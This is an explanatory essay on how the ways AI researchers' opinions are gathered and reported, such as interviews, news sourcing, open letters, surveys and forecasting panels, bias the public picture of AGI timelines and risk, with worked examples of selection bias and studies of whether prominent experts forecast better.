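# How asking famous AI researchers for their opinions biases our picture of the field

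## The ways AI researchers' opinions reach the public

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast it will improve and whether it could end in disaster. The public learns their opinions mostly secondhand, from podcast interviews with chief executives, newspaper stories that quote professors, and percentages in headlines. Many of these opinions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI differ, so a forecast of when it will arrive means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

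*Elicitation* is the specialist term for getting a person's judgment in a usable form. Interviewers do it through conversation, and survey teams use questionnaires. Some teams use a structured protocol, fixing the questions, their order, the feedback and the method of combining answers before anyone responds. In all of these methods, people decide who speaks and what to ask them.

### Who picks the speakers and who picks the questions

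In an interview book such as Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the interviewer picks the people and writes the questions. A podcast host also picks the guests, but the questions depend on the conversation, so two guests on the same show rarely get the same question. Guests also choose which invitations to accept.

In a news story, the reporter chooses whom to quote and which of their words to use, and an hour's call may end up as one sentence in print. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that a third of British articles from 2018 relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the number that relied on academics, and 12% of articles referred to Elon Musk. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*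 found that 67% of the people quoted in the *New York Times* worked in commercial technology. The newspaper also tended to use industry insiders as its experts on what a technology can do, and to present academics and nonprofit leaders as skeptics. People outside industry had less chance to voice their opinions in this coverage, though neither count shows that their opinions differ from those of the people quoted.

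An open letter's organizers choose its wording, and researchers choose only whether to sign. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, were among the signers. A signature shows that someone accepted the sentence, but readers can't tell whether a researcher who didn't sign disagreed with it, disliked the wording or was never invited.

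Opinions also reach the public through lists of individuals' estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The compiler picks the names and gathers figures that people gave elsewhere, so nobody has asked them all the same question. One widely read list includes a live streamer and two technology journalists alongside Hinton and Bengio. It dates an estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to 2025, although Legg gave it in an online exchange in 2011. It has two figures for Hinton because he gave both, 10–20% after taking everything into account and more than 50% as his own independent impression. Anyone who wants a single number for him has to drop one. People also copy from these lists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a figure of 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and its references for such figures include Wikipedia and the campaign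 group PauseAI, which are at least one step removed from the conversations in which people gave the numbers.

Surveyors use a rule to choose whom to ask, such as "everyone who published at this conference last year". But they still write the questions, and the people on the list decide whether to reply. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to researchers who have published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the head of the research team that runs the survey, 2,778 of them answered in 2023.

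Forecasting panels are smaller groups recruited to give probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, questioning its members repeatedly. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, domain experts and superforecasters forecast catastrophic risks and tried to persuade one another.

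Organizers of surveys and panels still steer attention by choosing the topics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey by the website AI Digest as a way to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automating AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and then to a range of dangers. A respondent who worries about something else can answer every question honestly without getting a chance to mention it.

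### Who answers, and how good the answers are

Suppose a country has 400 dentists, and 100 of them distrust a new filling. A pollster could use the national register, which lists all 400, as a *sampling frame*, the list of people who could be asked. A reporter who calls the 12 dentists in her phone is using a much smaller sampling frame.

*Selection bias* arises when a person's chance of being heard depends on their opinion, or on something correlated with it. Suppose the reporter looks for dentists who have published an article about the filling. Forty of the 100 doubters have written one, but only 20 of the 300 satisfied dentists have. Two thirds of her possible sources therefore distrust the filling, compared with a quarter of all the dentists. Interviewing famous AI researchers could create the same bias if strong opinions help make a researcher well known.

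*Nonresponse bias* arises when the people who decline to answer differ in opinion from those who answer. Suppose a health ministry writes to all 400 dentists to ask whether they trust a filling, and 100 of them do not. Half of the doubters reply, because they care about the matter, but only a fifth of the others do. The ministry receives 50 replies from doubters and 60 from the others, and concludes that 45% of dentists distrust the filling. A low response rate alone does not cause this error. If a fifth of each group had replied, the ministry would have received only 80 replies but reached the correct figure of 25%.

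Even a perfect sample of researchers can be wrong about the future. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" on 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on 70 of them and overconfident if it rains on only 50. Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by saying 30% every morning, but that doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

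The *Brier score* penalizes that sort of forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a man who always says 30% averages 0.21 over many days. A colleague who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one averages 0.01, even though she is less well calibrated than he is, since it always rains when she says 90%.

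Both measures need outcomes, and forecasts about AGI have hardly any yet, since nobody can score a probability for 2050 in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, counts the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Language models drafted most of the report, and its human authors checked it.

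### Three questions that people confuse

Readers may want to know what famous researchers think, what researchers in general think, or what is likely to happen. A method can be good for answering one of these questions and poor for another.

An interview with Geoffrey Hinton shows what he thinks at least as well as a survey of thousands would. But interviews with famous researchers are a poor guide to what researchers in general think, because the interviewers chose from a very small group and probably chose people for reasons related to their opinions. Learning what researchers in general think requires a survey with a long list of researchers and a serious effort to get replies.

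Neither method is designed to find out what is likely to happen. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports ESPAI's results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". They expect familiarity with the technology to help respondents make educated guesses, but warn against treating those guesses as a reliable guide to the truth.

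The group that best represents the field is not necessarily the best at forecasting. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares the leaders of AI companies with published researchers and several groups of forecasters. The leaders are a poor sample of opinion because they chose the business believing in it and have funding to raise. The review nonetheless ranks them among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic, and notes that they see the next generation of systems before anyone else. Published researchers are less affected by selection bias, but the review faults them for inconsistent answers and a lack of forecasting expertise. It finds no group especially reliable about AGI. A reader could therefore reasonably give company leaders' forecasts some weight, even while ignoring them as a guide to what the field thinks.

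A survey can likewise measure researchers' opinions accurately even if their forecasts turn out wrong. AI Impacts points out that people have often assumed that nobody working in AI worries about it as an existential threat to humanity. Thousands of survey answers refute that assumption, whether or not the forecasts come true. This seems right, and it is a claim only about what researchers think.

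Forecasting what will happen may not even require people. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the models' median probability for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 was 6%. There is some reason to take such numbers seriously, even though they aren't any expert's opinion, because an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark in July.

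Writers often confuse questions about the future with questions about what people believe or want. Under the heading "When Will AGI Arrive?", *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) mostly reports the views of different groups. It cites a survey median for human-level AI, researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction, and a magazine poll in which 46% of readers wanted AI development halted. A table of dates from "leading AI experts" follows. It lists 2028–2030 for Hinton and gives the source as "various statements", so a reader can't find what he said or learn what he meant by AGI.

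### From a belief to a published number

An opinion goes through several steps before it reaches print. Someone chooses which researcher to ask. The researcher forms a judgment, and then has reasons to speak up, exaggerate or keep quiet. Someone words the question, and if several researchers answer, someone combines their answers into one figure. Care at a later step cannot undo a mistake at an earlier one, so calculating an exact average does not correct for a badly chosen group.

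The dashboard's announcement opens with a comparison that involves most of these steps. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, whereas experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2% by 2050. The expert figure comes from the LEAP panel. The institute recruited the panel's experts, whereas Amodei's estimate is famous because he runs a leading AI company.

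Their judgments may also differ, and sharing a definition does not remove that disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

Incentives are harder to see, because a reader gets someone's estimate but has to guess at the motive behind it. After the 2023 statement on extinction risk, some newspapers raised the suspicion that the technology leaders who signed it wanted publicity or rules that would suit their own companies. Other people, such as employees with cautious employers, have reasons to say less than they believe.

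The wording of the question matters a great deal here. The Axios article that the institute links to for Amodei's estimate had a headline about a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. The panel's forecast was for something like an AI-caused event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Some of the gap between 25% and 2% is disagreement and some may be wording, but we can't tell from the two numbers alone how much is due to each.

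Organizers of panels try to prevent this by defining terms in advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

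A podcast guest who says "AGI by 2030" has usually promised nothing so specific.

Answers to even a careful question can be misreported. LEAP's organizers asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario, but someone who thinks rapid progress very unlikely might still expect a fifth of the panel to choose that scenario. After criticism from readers, recorded in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute rewrote the passage in its report to match the question.

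Whoever reports a survey also chooses how to combine the answers. If nine people put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and a tenth puts it at 95%, the median (the middle answer) is 5%, but the mean is 14%. The 2023 survey had almost the same median and mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes its mean estimate of the risk of extinction within 100 years, 14.4%, while the median answer to the same question was 5%. In their summary, Grace and colleagues instead report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A newspaper could accurately print any of these figures as what AI researchers think of the danger.

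## Who gets asked, and who agrees to answer

Before the public hears what a researcher thinks about AGI, that researcher has to enter the field, become prominent in it, get onto an interviewer's list, agree to talk, and say something worth quoting. Selection bias can enter at each step. Even if people with one opinion are only slightly more likely than others to get through each step, the combined distortion can be large.

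### How large the distortion can be

Statisticians have a short formula for selection bias. Give each researcher an *opinion* score, which is 1 for someone who expects AGI within ten years and 0 for anyone else. Give each a *being heard* score too, which is 1 if the public hears from them and 0 if it doesn't. The bias is the share of people heard who expect AGI within ten years, minus the share of the whole field who do:

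bias = Cov(opinion, being heard) / P(being heard)

P(being heard) is the fraction of researchers who reach the public. Cov is the covariance, the average of opinion × being heard minus the product of the two separate averages. It is zero if people with short timelines, meaning those who expect AGI soon, reach the public as often as their colleagues do. The derivation starts with the average opinion among the people heard, which is the average of opinion × being heard, divided by P(being heard). Subtracting the average opinion of the whole field and putting everything over P(being heard) leaves the covariance in the numerator.

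Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them expect AGI within ten years. Of these 200, 10% speak publicly, which makes 20 people. Only 2% of the other 800 do, which makes 16. The public hears 36 voices, and 20 of them, or 56%, expect AGI within ten years, although only 20% of the field does. The formula gives the same answer:

Cov = 0.020 − (0.2 × 0.036) = 0.0128

bias = 0.0128 / 0.036 ≈ 0.36, or 36 percentage points

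More interviews would not reduce the bias, because it comes from one group being five times as likely as the other to speak. If five times as many people from each group spoke up, the public would hear from 180 people, 100 of them with short timelines, which is still 56%.

Researchers with short timelines can be heavily overrepresented in public even if no single editor or host strongly favors them. A researcher already in the field has to pass four more steps to reach the public. If people with short timelines are one and a half times as likely as their colleagues to pass each step, they are about five times as likely to reach the public, since 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1. Some steps may instead favor people with longer timelines, which would partly cancel the effect.

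Interviews can't measure this bias because they don't show what the silent researchers think. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) raises this problem about concern over AI risk, which could have come from "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". The survey's results suggested that many quieter researchers shared the concern. About two thirds of respondents thought that a well-known argument about the danger of advanced AI identified at least a moderately important problem.

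Asking a famous researcher what colleagues think is also unreliable. In the same survey, more than half of respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at everything, but their forecasts varied widely.

### The 23 people in *Architects of Intelligence*

Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) is a good case for studying selection, because Ford explains how he chose his interviewees and prints the dates they gave him. Between February and August 2018 he spoke to 23 people, seeking some of the most prominent scientists and entrepreneurs in AI. He calls drawing up such a list "a subjective exercise", but is confident that almost anyone who knows the field well would name many of the same people. He is probably right, but that agreement wouldn't show that prominent people share the views of the rest of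 the field.

Ford chose his 23 interviewees for variety as well as fame. Seven were leading figures in deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind most recent progress. He describes the rest as generally agnostic about deep learning, or even critical of it. He included the philosopher Nick Bostrom to give balanced coverage to the fear that a very intelligent machine might escape human control. Choosing for variety makes a better book, but the interviewer then decides each camp's share of the interviews, which may be far from its share of the field.

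Ford asked everyone he interviewed for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that human-level AI exists. He reports that five declined despite his "best persuasive efforts", and that most of the other 18 wanted to stay anonymous. Their guesses were 2029, 2036, 2038, 2040, 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two), 2118 (three), 2168 (two), 2188 and 2200. Thirteen of the 18 guesses fall a multiple of ten years after 2018, so most people seem to have answered with a round number such as "fifty years" or "a century".

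The book gives the mean, 2099. The median is 2093, halfway between the ninth guess and the tenth. Neither figure includes the five people who declined, whose answers could have moved the median within a fifty-year range. With them included, the median would be the twelfth of 23 answers. If all five privately held very early dates, that would be the seventh answer on the printed list, 2068. If all five held very late dates, or thought it would never happen, it would be the twelfth on the list, 2118. The mean has no upper limit, since "never" can't be averaged.

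Only two of the 18 people who gave Ford a guess let him print their names beside it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave 2200, the earliest and latest dates on the list, so a reader who saw only the named forecasts would have learned nothing about the 16 people in between. The chance of picking that pair at random from the 18 is 1 in 153. This is a single case, but it suggests that people with unusual opinions are more willing to state them publicly.

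Ford noticed that his group was "quite pessimistic" compared with earlier surveys, most of which had put human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. The refusals cannot explain this, because even the lowest possible median, 2068, is later than 2050. The cause could be the people he chose or the question, which did not define human-level AI. Either way, his famous researchers gave later dates than larger groups had, so fame does not always go with short timelines.

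The date of 2099 is now a historical record of what 18 people guessed in 2018. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the LEAP panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

### Who enters the field

Selection begins before anyone is famous, when people choose what to work on. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, and that those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to specialize in AGI. ("Optimistic" here means expecting human-level AI soon, whether or not that would be good.) If so, AI researchers would give earlier dates for human-level AI than equally well-informed people chosen at random.

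AI Impacts drew its evidence from the MIRI dataset, an old collection of public predictions named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median AGI researcher in it expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field, though AI Impacts considers that comparison less clear. The dataset has only 13 statements made since 2000 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers and 12 by everyone else.

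AI Impacts admits that the gap could also exist because AGI researchers know more about AGI, so it treats two decades as roughly the most that selection could account for. This seems fair, and it means we can't tell from the dataset how much of the gap, if any, is an error.

Other surveys also found that people who work on AGI give earlier dates. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) compared attendees of different AI conferences and found that those at a conference on human-level AI had the shortest timelines. When computer scientist Toby Walsh planned the survey in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he wanted more experts who did not specialize in AGI because he expected them to be more cautious.

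The comparison with outsiders is less consistent. Walsh's AI experts gave a median date of 2061 and his roboticists 2065, but his non-experts gave 2039. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. For example, the median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. So there is better evidence that AGI specialists differ from other AI researchers than that AI researchers differ from everyone else.

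### Whom journalists call

The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* covered the 150 most-cited academics in AI in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. It counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned each one in connection with AI up to September 2019. The ten most-mentioned academics received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States. Well over half of the 300 had no mentions.

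A statistical model showed no relationship between academics' citations and their mentions, but a strong one between mentions and ties to industry. The ten most-cited academics in Britain received 7.5% of the mentions, and the ten most-cited in the United States received 3.6%. The 16% of academics who had ties to a company received 65% of the mentions, although they had only 18% of the citations. In the model, academics with such ties had about 35 times as many mentions as those without them in Britain, and 21 times as many in the United States. The advantage is clearly large, though these estimates of its size are very uncertain.

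Journalists told the Reuters Institute that they use the same people repeatedly partly because they have little time and a new source may not give them a usable quotation. One said that reporters stick for too long with anyone who has "a plausible manner and speaks well". A tabloid reporter described rewriting material that other journalists had gathered, so one appearance in the news can lead to several more without anyone calling the researcher again.

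Companies also help to decide what the news is about. The Reuters Institute's earlier study of British coverage found that nearly 60% of articles on AI focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Reporters covering a product launch will naturally call the company that made the product, and large technology companies have big press offices to answer them. But these companies also hire academics who are already well known, so fame may sometimes lead to a company job rather than result from one.

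The pattern was still there in 2024. Tech Policy Press examined *New York Times* articles on AI and found that 61% of the people mentioned in them worked in commercial technology and 3.5% in civil society organizations.

This narrow choice of sources distorts the picture only if people in industry hold different opinions. In general, their forecasts of AI progress may not differ much from those of other experts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people working in industry, and found that the differences between their forecasts were small and rarely statistically significant. That finding may not apply to the people reporters call, who are seldom chosen at random. Engineers at AI companies and professors might also well disagree on other subjects, such as whether the government should regulate those companies.

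### What is worth publishing

Once someone has agreed to talk, what they say affects whether it gets published. AI Impacts (2015) gives several reasons to expect that early predicted dates for human-level AI are published more often than late ones. People who think it is ten years away have more reason to talk about it than people who think it is a century away, and publishers have more reason to want their books.

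Some forecasts also go missing without anyone rejecting them. Suppose ten authors write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it would be part of the life they describe. Those who expect it later will probably leave it out, so anyone who searches the ten books for predictions will find only the early ones.

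People who compile lists of predictions can make the same mistake. Kurzweil bet the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. Both men had made a forecast, but the MIRI dataset included only Kurzweil's.

People with unusual opinions may also be keener to state them, which would bring both very early and very late dates into print. AI Impacts gives the example of homeopathy, where "homeopathy works" gets more search results than "homeopathy doesn't work", though that probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. Kurzweil and Brooks, the two people willing to give Ford a date on the record, fit this pattern.

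To estimate the overall effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, where silence and novelty should matter less. The median date in the statements was earlier by less than a decade, according to what AI Impacts calls a very rough estimate. This gap is small compared with the fifty-year range left by the five refusals in Ford's book. But it is an average over many predictions, so someone who follows only two or three well-known people could be much further off.

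### Whether prominent researchers think differently

Hearing mostly from the most prominent researchers would do little harm if they held the same opinions as everyone else. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) makes it possible to check whether they do. It reports a survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, of four groups, including the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. The survey asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which it defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

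| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average chance that HLMI leads to existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

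The most-cited authors answered much like the members of an ordinary professional association in Greece, on both timing and danger. People at the AGI conferences gave a median date ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did, and about three times the chance of catastrophe. In this survey, a person's area of the field mattered more than their prominence. But fewer than 30 people answered in each of the first two groups, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

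The survey's results also depended heavily on who agreed to answer. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences in the table, so the attendees knew who was asking. Those attendees made up 36% of the people invited but 68% of those who replied. The median of all 170 answers was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, although the other three groups each had a median of 2048 or later. Walsh complained that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts.

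Some people refused to answer because of their views on AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote talk at the philosophy conference, considered any talk of imminent superintelligence misguided and wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If many skeptics refused, the survey would make researchers look more confident about HLMI than they were.

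To check whether the people who had not replied expected HLMI later, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them, 17 from the most-cited group, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from the most-cited group gave an average date of about 2025, 25 years earlier than their group's median, and the third gave a later date than the median for the philosophy conference. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because 25 of the 28 still refused or ignored the request, and they probably included people who objected as strongly as Dreyfus.

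It is hard to know how common such refusals are. The head of the ESPAI team at AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who avoided the survey because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such researchers might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely.

The 2016 edition of ESPAI is a larger test of whether prominence matters. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They defined HLMI more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They checked which characteristics of respondents were associated with earlier or later predicted dates for HLMI.

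Neither respondents' citation counts nor their years in the field predicted when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A one-standard-deviation increase in citations, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with an expected wait about 10% shorter, but the margin of error runs from roughly 30% shorter to 17% longer, so there may be no effect. Where respondents took their first degree mattered far more. As a group, those who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it the same chance within 74. Interviewing mostly people educated in North America could therefore introduce a much larger bias than interviewing mostly highly cited people.

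This result also makes it less worrying that highly cited researchers are harder to survey, because if citations have little to do with timelines, missing some of these researchers changes the forecast little. In 2016, respondents averaged about 2,700 citations, while a sample of non-respondents averaged about 4,500. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

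But citations measure a researcher's standing among scientists, and the Reuters Institute found no detectable connection between that standing and appearing in the news. So the people the public hears from could have unusual opinions even if highly cited researchers do not. The heads of AI companies clearly do. Murphy and colleagues set out to recruit prominent experts for LEAP, including top-cited scientists and people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. When they published their first results in November 2025, the leaders of the top AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, and most of the panel rejected such short timelines. The panel also had a problem with who agreed to take part, but adjusting the answers to match the people invited barely changed the results.

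## Whether famous experts judge better

Tests suggest that fame and professional standing are weak guides to accuracy, but most of these tests have used biologists, economists and political experts rather than people who work in AI. The AI researchers and executives who appear most often in the news may hold unusual opinions, but they would still be worth listening to if they judged better than their colleagues, as many interviewers seem to assume.

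### Six workshops in the life sciences

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether higher-status experts judge better. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010 and collected answers from 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, from relative novices to people with decades of experience.

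Participants briefly introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute. Then each person privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 ("no expertise") to 10 ("highly expert"), based on how well they expected that person to do on a test. A person's status was the average rating they received from the others.

The test had five to ten questions about the group's own subject, with factual answers taken from sources such as regulatory databases and experimental results not yet published. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They answered alone, looked at a chart of everybody's answers, discussed the differences with a facilitator's help, and answered again in private.

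Burgman and colleagues scored the best guesses. The questions had different units, so they rescaled each one to make the group's lowest value 0 and its highest value 1, counting the true answer as one of the values. They then calculated each person's *average log-ratio error*, which is the average over all questions of:

|log₁₀((*r* + 1) / (*x* + 1))|

Here *r* is the rescaled guess and *x* is the rescaled truth. Suppose the values for a question run from 20 to 120 and the truth is 70. A guess of 100 gives *r* = 0.8 and the truth gives *x* = 0.5, so the error is log₁₀(1.8 / 1.5), or about 0.08. A perfect guess scores 0 and the worst possible guess scores about 0.3.

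Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. In every workshop, people with more years of experience received higher ratings. But these ratings had little to do with who got the answers right:

| Workshop | People | Correlation of status with error, before discussion | Correlation of status with error, after discussion |
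|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

These are correlations with error, so a negative number means that high-status people did *better*. Four of the six correlations are negative before discussion, and five of the six after it. None is statistically significant, but in groups this small a correlation would have to be strong to reach significance: stronger than about 0.4 in a group of 25, or 0.55 in a group of 13.

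The average of the six correlations, giving more weight to larger groups, is about −0.18 in both rounds. If that is the true correlation and the scores follow a bell curve, trusting the higher-status person in a random pair would mean picking the more accurate one about 56% of the time. Burgman and colleagues conclude that only testing, not status, can identify the accurate people in a group. This seems right for finding the single best person, but their results are also what one would expect if status were a weak guide, slightly better than chance.

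Discussion helped more than status did. Average accuracy improved substantially after discussion in all six workshops. In five of them, the group's average guess after discussion was about as good as or better than those of its highest-status member. The exception was the risk analysis workshop, where the highest-status person was the second most accurate and slightly beat the group's average.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the highest-status people, because it uses their answers from before the discussion but the group's answers from after it. The group's advantage comes partly from averaging and partly from what everyone learned by talking, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Several of the most experienced frog ecologists improved a lot after hearing other opinions, which is why the correlation in that workshop changed so much. Anyone who had interviewed them alone would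 have got their less accurate answers from before the discussion.

### Professors who predicted an experiment

A larger study, *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017), found even less benefit from professional standing. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes under different incentives, such as a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 points. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, the results for three of the incentives and asked them to predict how hard people had worked under 15 others.

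Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. When DellaVigna and Pope split the academics into three groups by citations, the least-cited group was the most accurate. The highly cited academics don't seem to have rushed the survey, since they took as long over it as the others. Academics who had written a paper on a particular incentive were no more accurate about it. The academics had expected the 15 most-cited among them to do better than the rest, but those 15 did worse.

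Accuracy on one question did predict accuracy on others. People who accurately forecast the effect of a 4-cent bonus, which they could work out from results they had already seen, also tended to do better on the other forecasts. This relationship was much stronger among students and online workers than among academics. By combining it with measures of effort and confidence, DellaVigna and Pope could select a group, made up of a fifth of the students, that beat the typical academic by 15%, but the same method hardly helped them choose among the academics. Averaging worked better, since the academics' average forecast beat 96% of the individuals.

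The experiment was artificial, and the academics spent only about 20 minutes on their forecasts. DellaVigna and Pope think experts might have more of an advantage on questions that require detailed knowledge of institutions, or when they have time to study the problem.

Other research on predicting scientific results is mixed. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports on people who judged whether published findings would replicate. Their accuracy had no detectable relationship with education, publications or experience, although people who knew more about statistics did moderately better.

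Cancer researchers are a partial exception. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017), 138 experts forecast whether repeats of six laboratory studies would succeed. Those with a higher h-index, a measure that combines publications and citations, were more accurate. But experts did worse on studies close to their own specialty, and the more confident they were, the worse they did. On average they gave a 75% chance that a repeat would reach statistical significance, but none of the five with known results did. Their Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, averaged 0.40. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

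All five repeats failed, so the most pessimistic people automatically got the best scores. The results therefore don't show whether the highly cited researchers were better judges of these particular studies or just more pessimistic about research in general.

### Political experts and the media

The best-known evidence that famous experts tend to forecast worse comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose *Expert political judgment* (2006) reports on forecasts he collected from 284 political experts over almost 20 years. According to a review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, he usually asked them how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

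The experts in Philip Tetlock's study barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome the same probability. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates but worse than simply predicting that recent trends would continue. They were also overconfident. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Their accuracy did not depend on years of experience or on whether they were forecasting within their own specialty.

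How people thought did make a difference. Tetlock contrasts "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, with "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and doubt the grand ones. Foxes were better calibrated and better at giving high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. They also learned more from unexpected events, changing their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

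Tetlock found that experts who thought in a balanced way, in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other", tended to be less overconfident (*r* = .37) and less in the limelight (*r* = .28). Both correlations are modest. If balanced thinking and prominence each follow a bell curve, the more balanced of two random experts would still be the more prominent one about 41% of the time. Tetlock believes that the cause runs both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention.

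He gives the example of a television producer choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and one who describes forces on both sides and concludes that probably not much will change. The second expert is more likely to be right, since coups are rare, but makes duller television.

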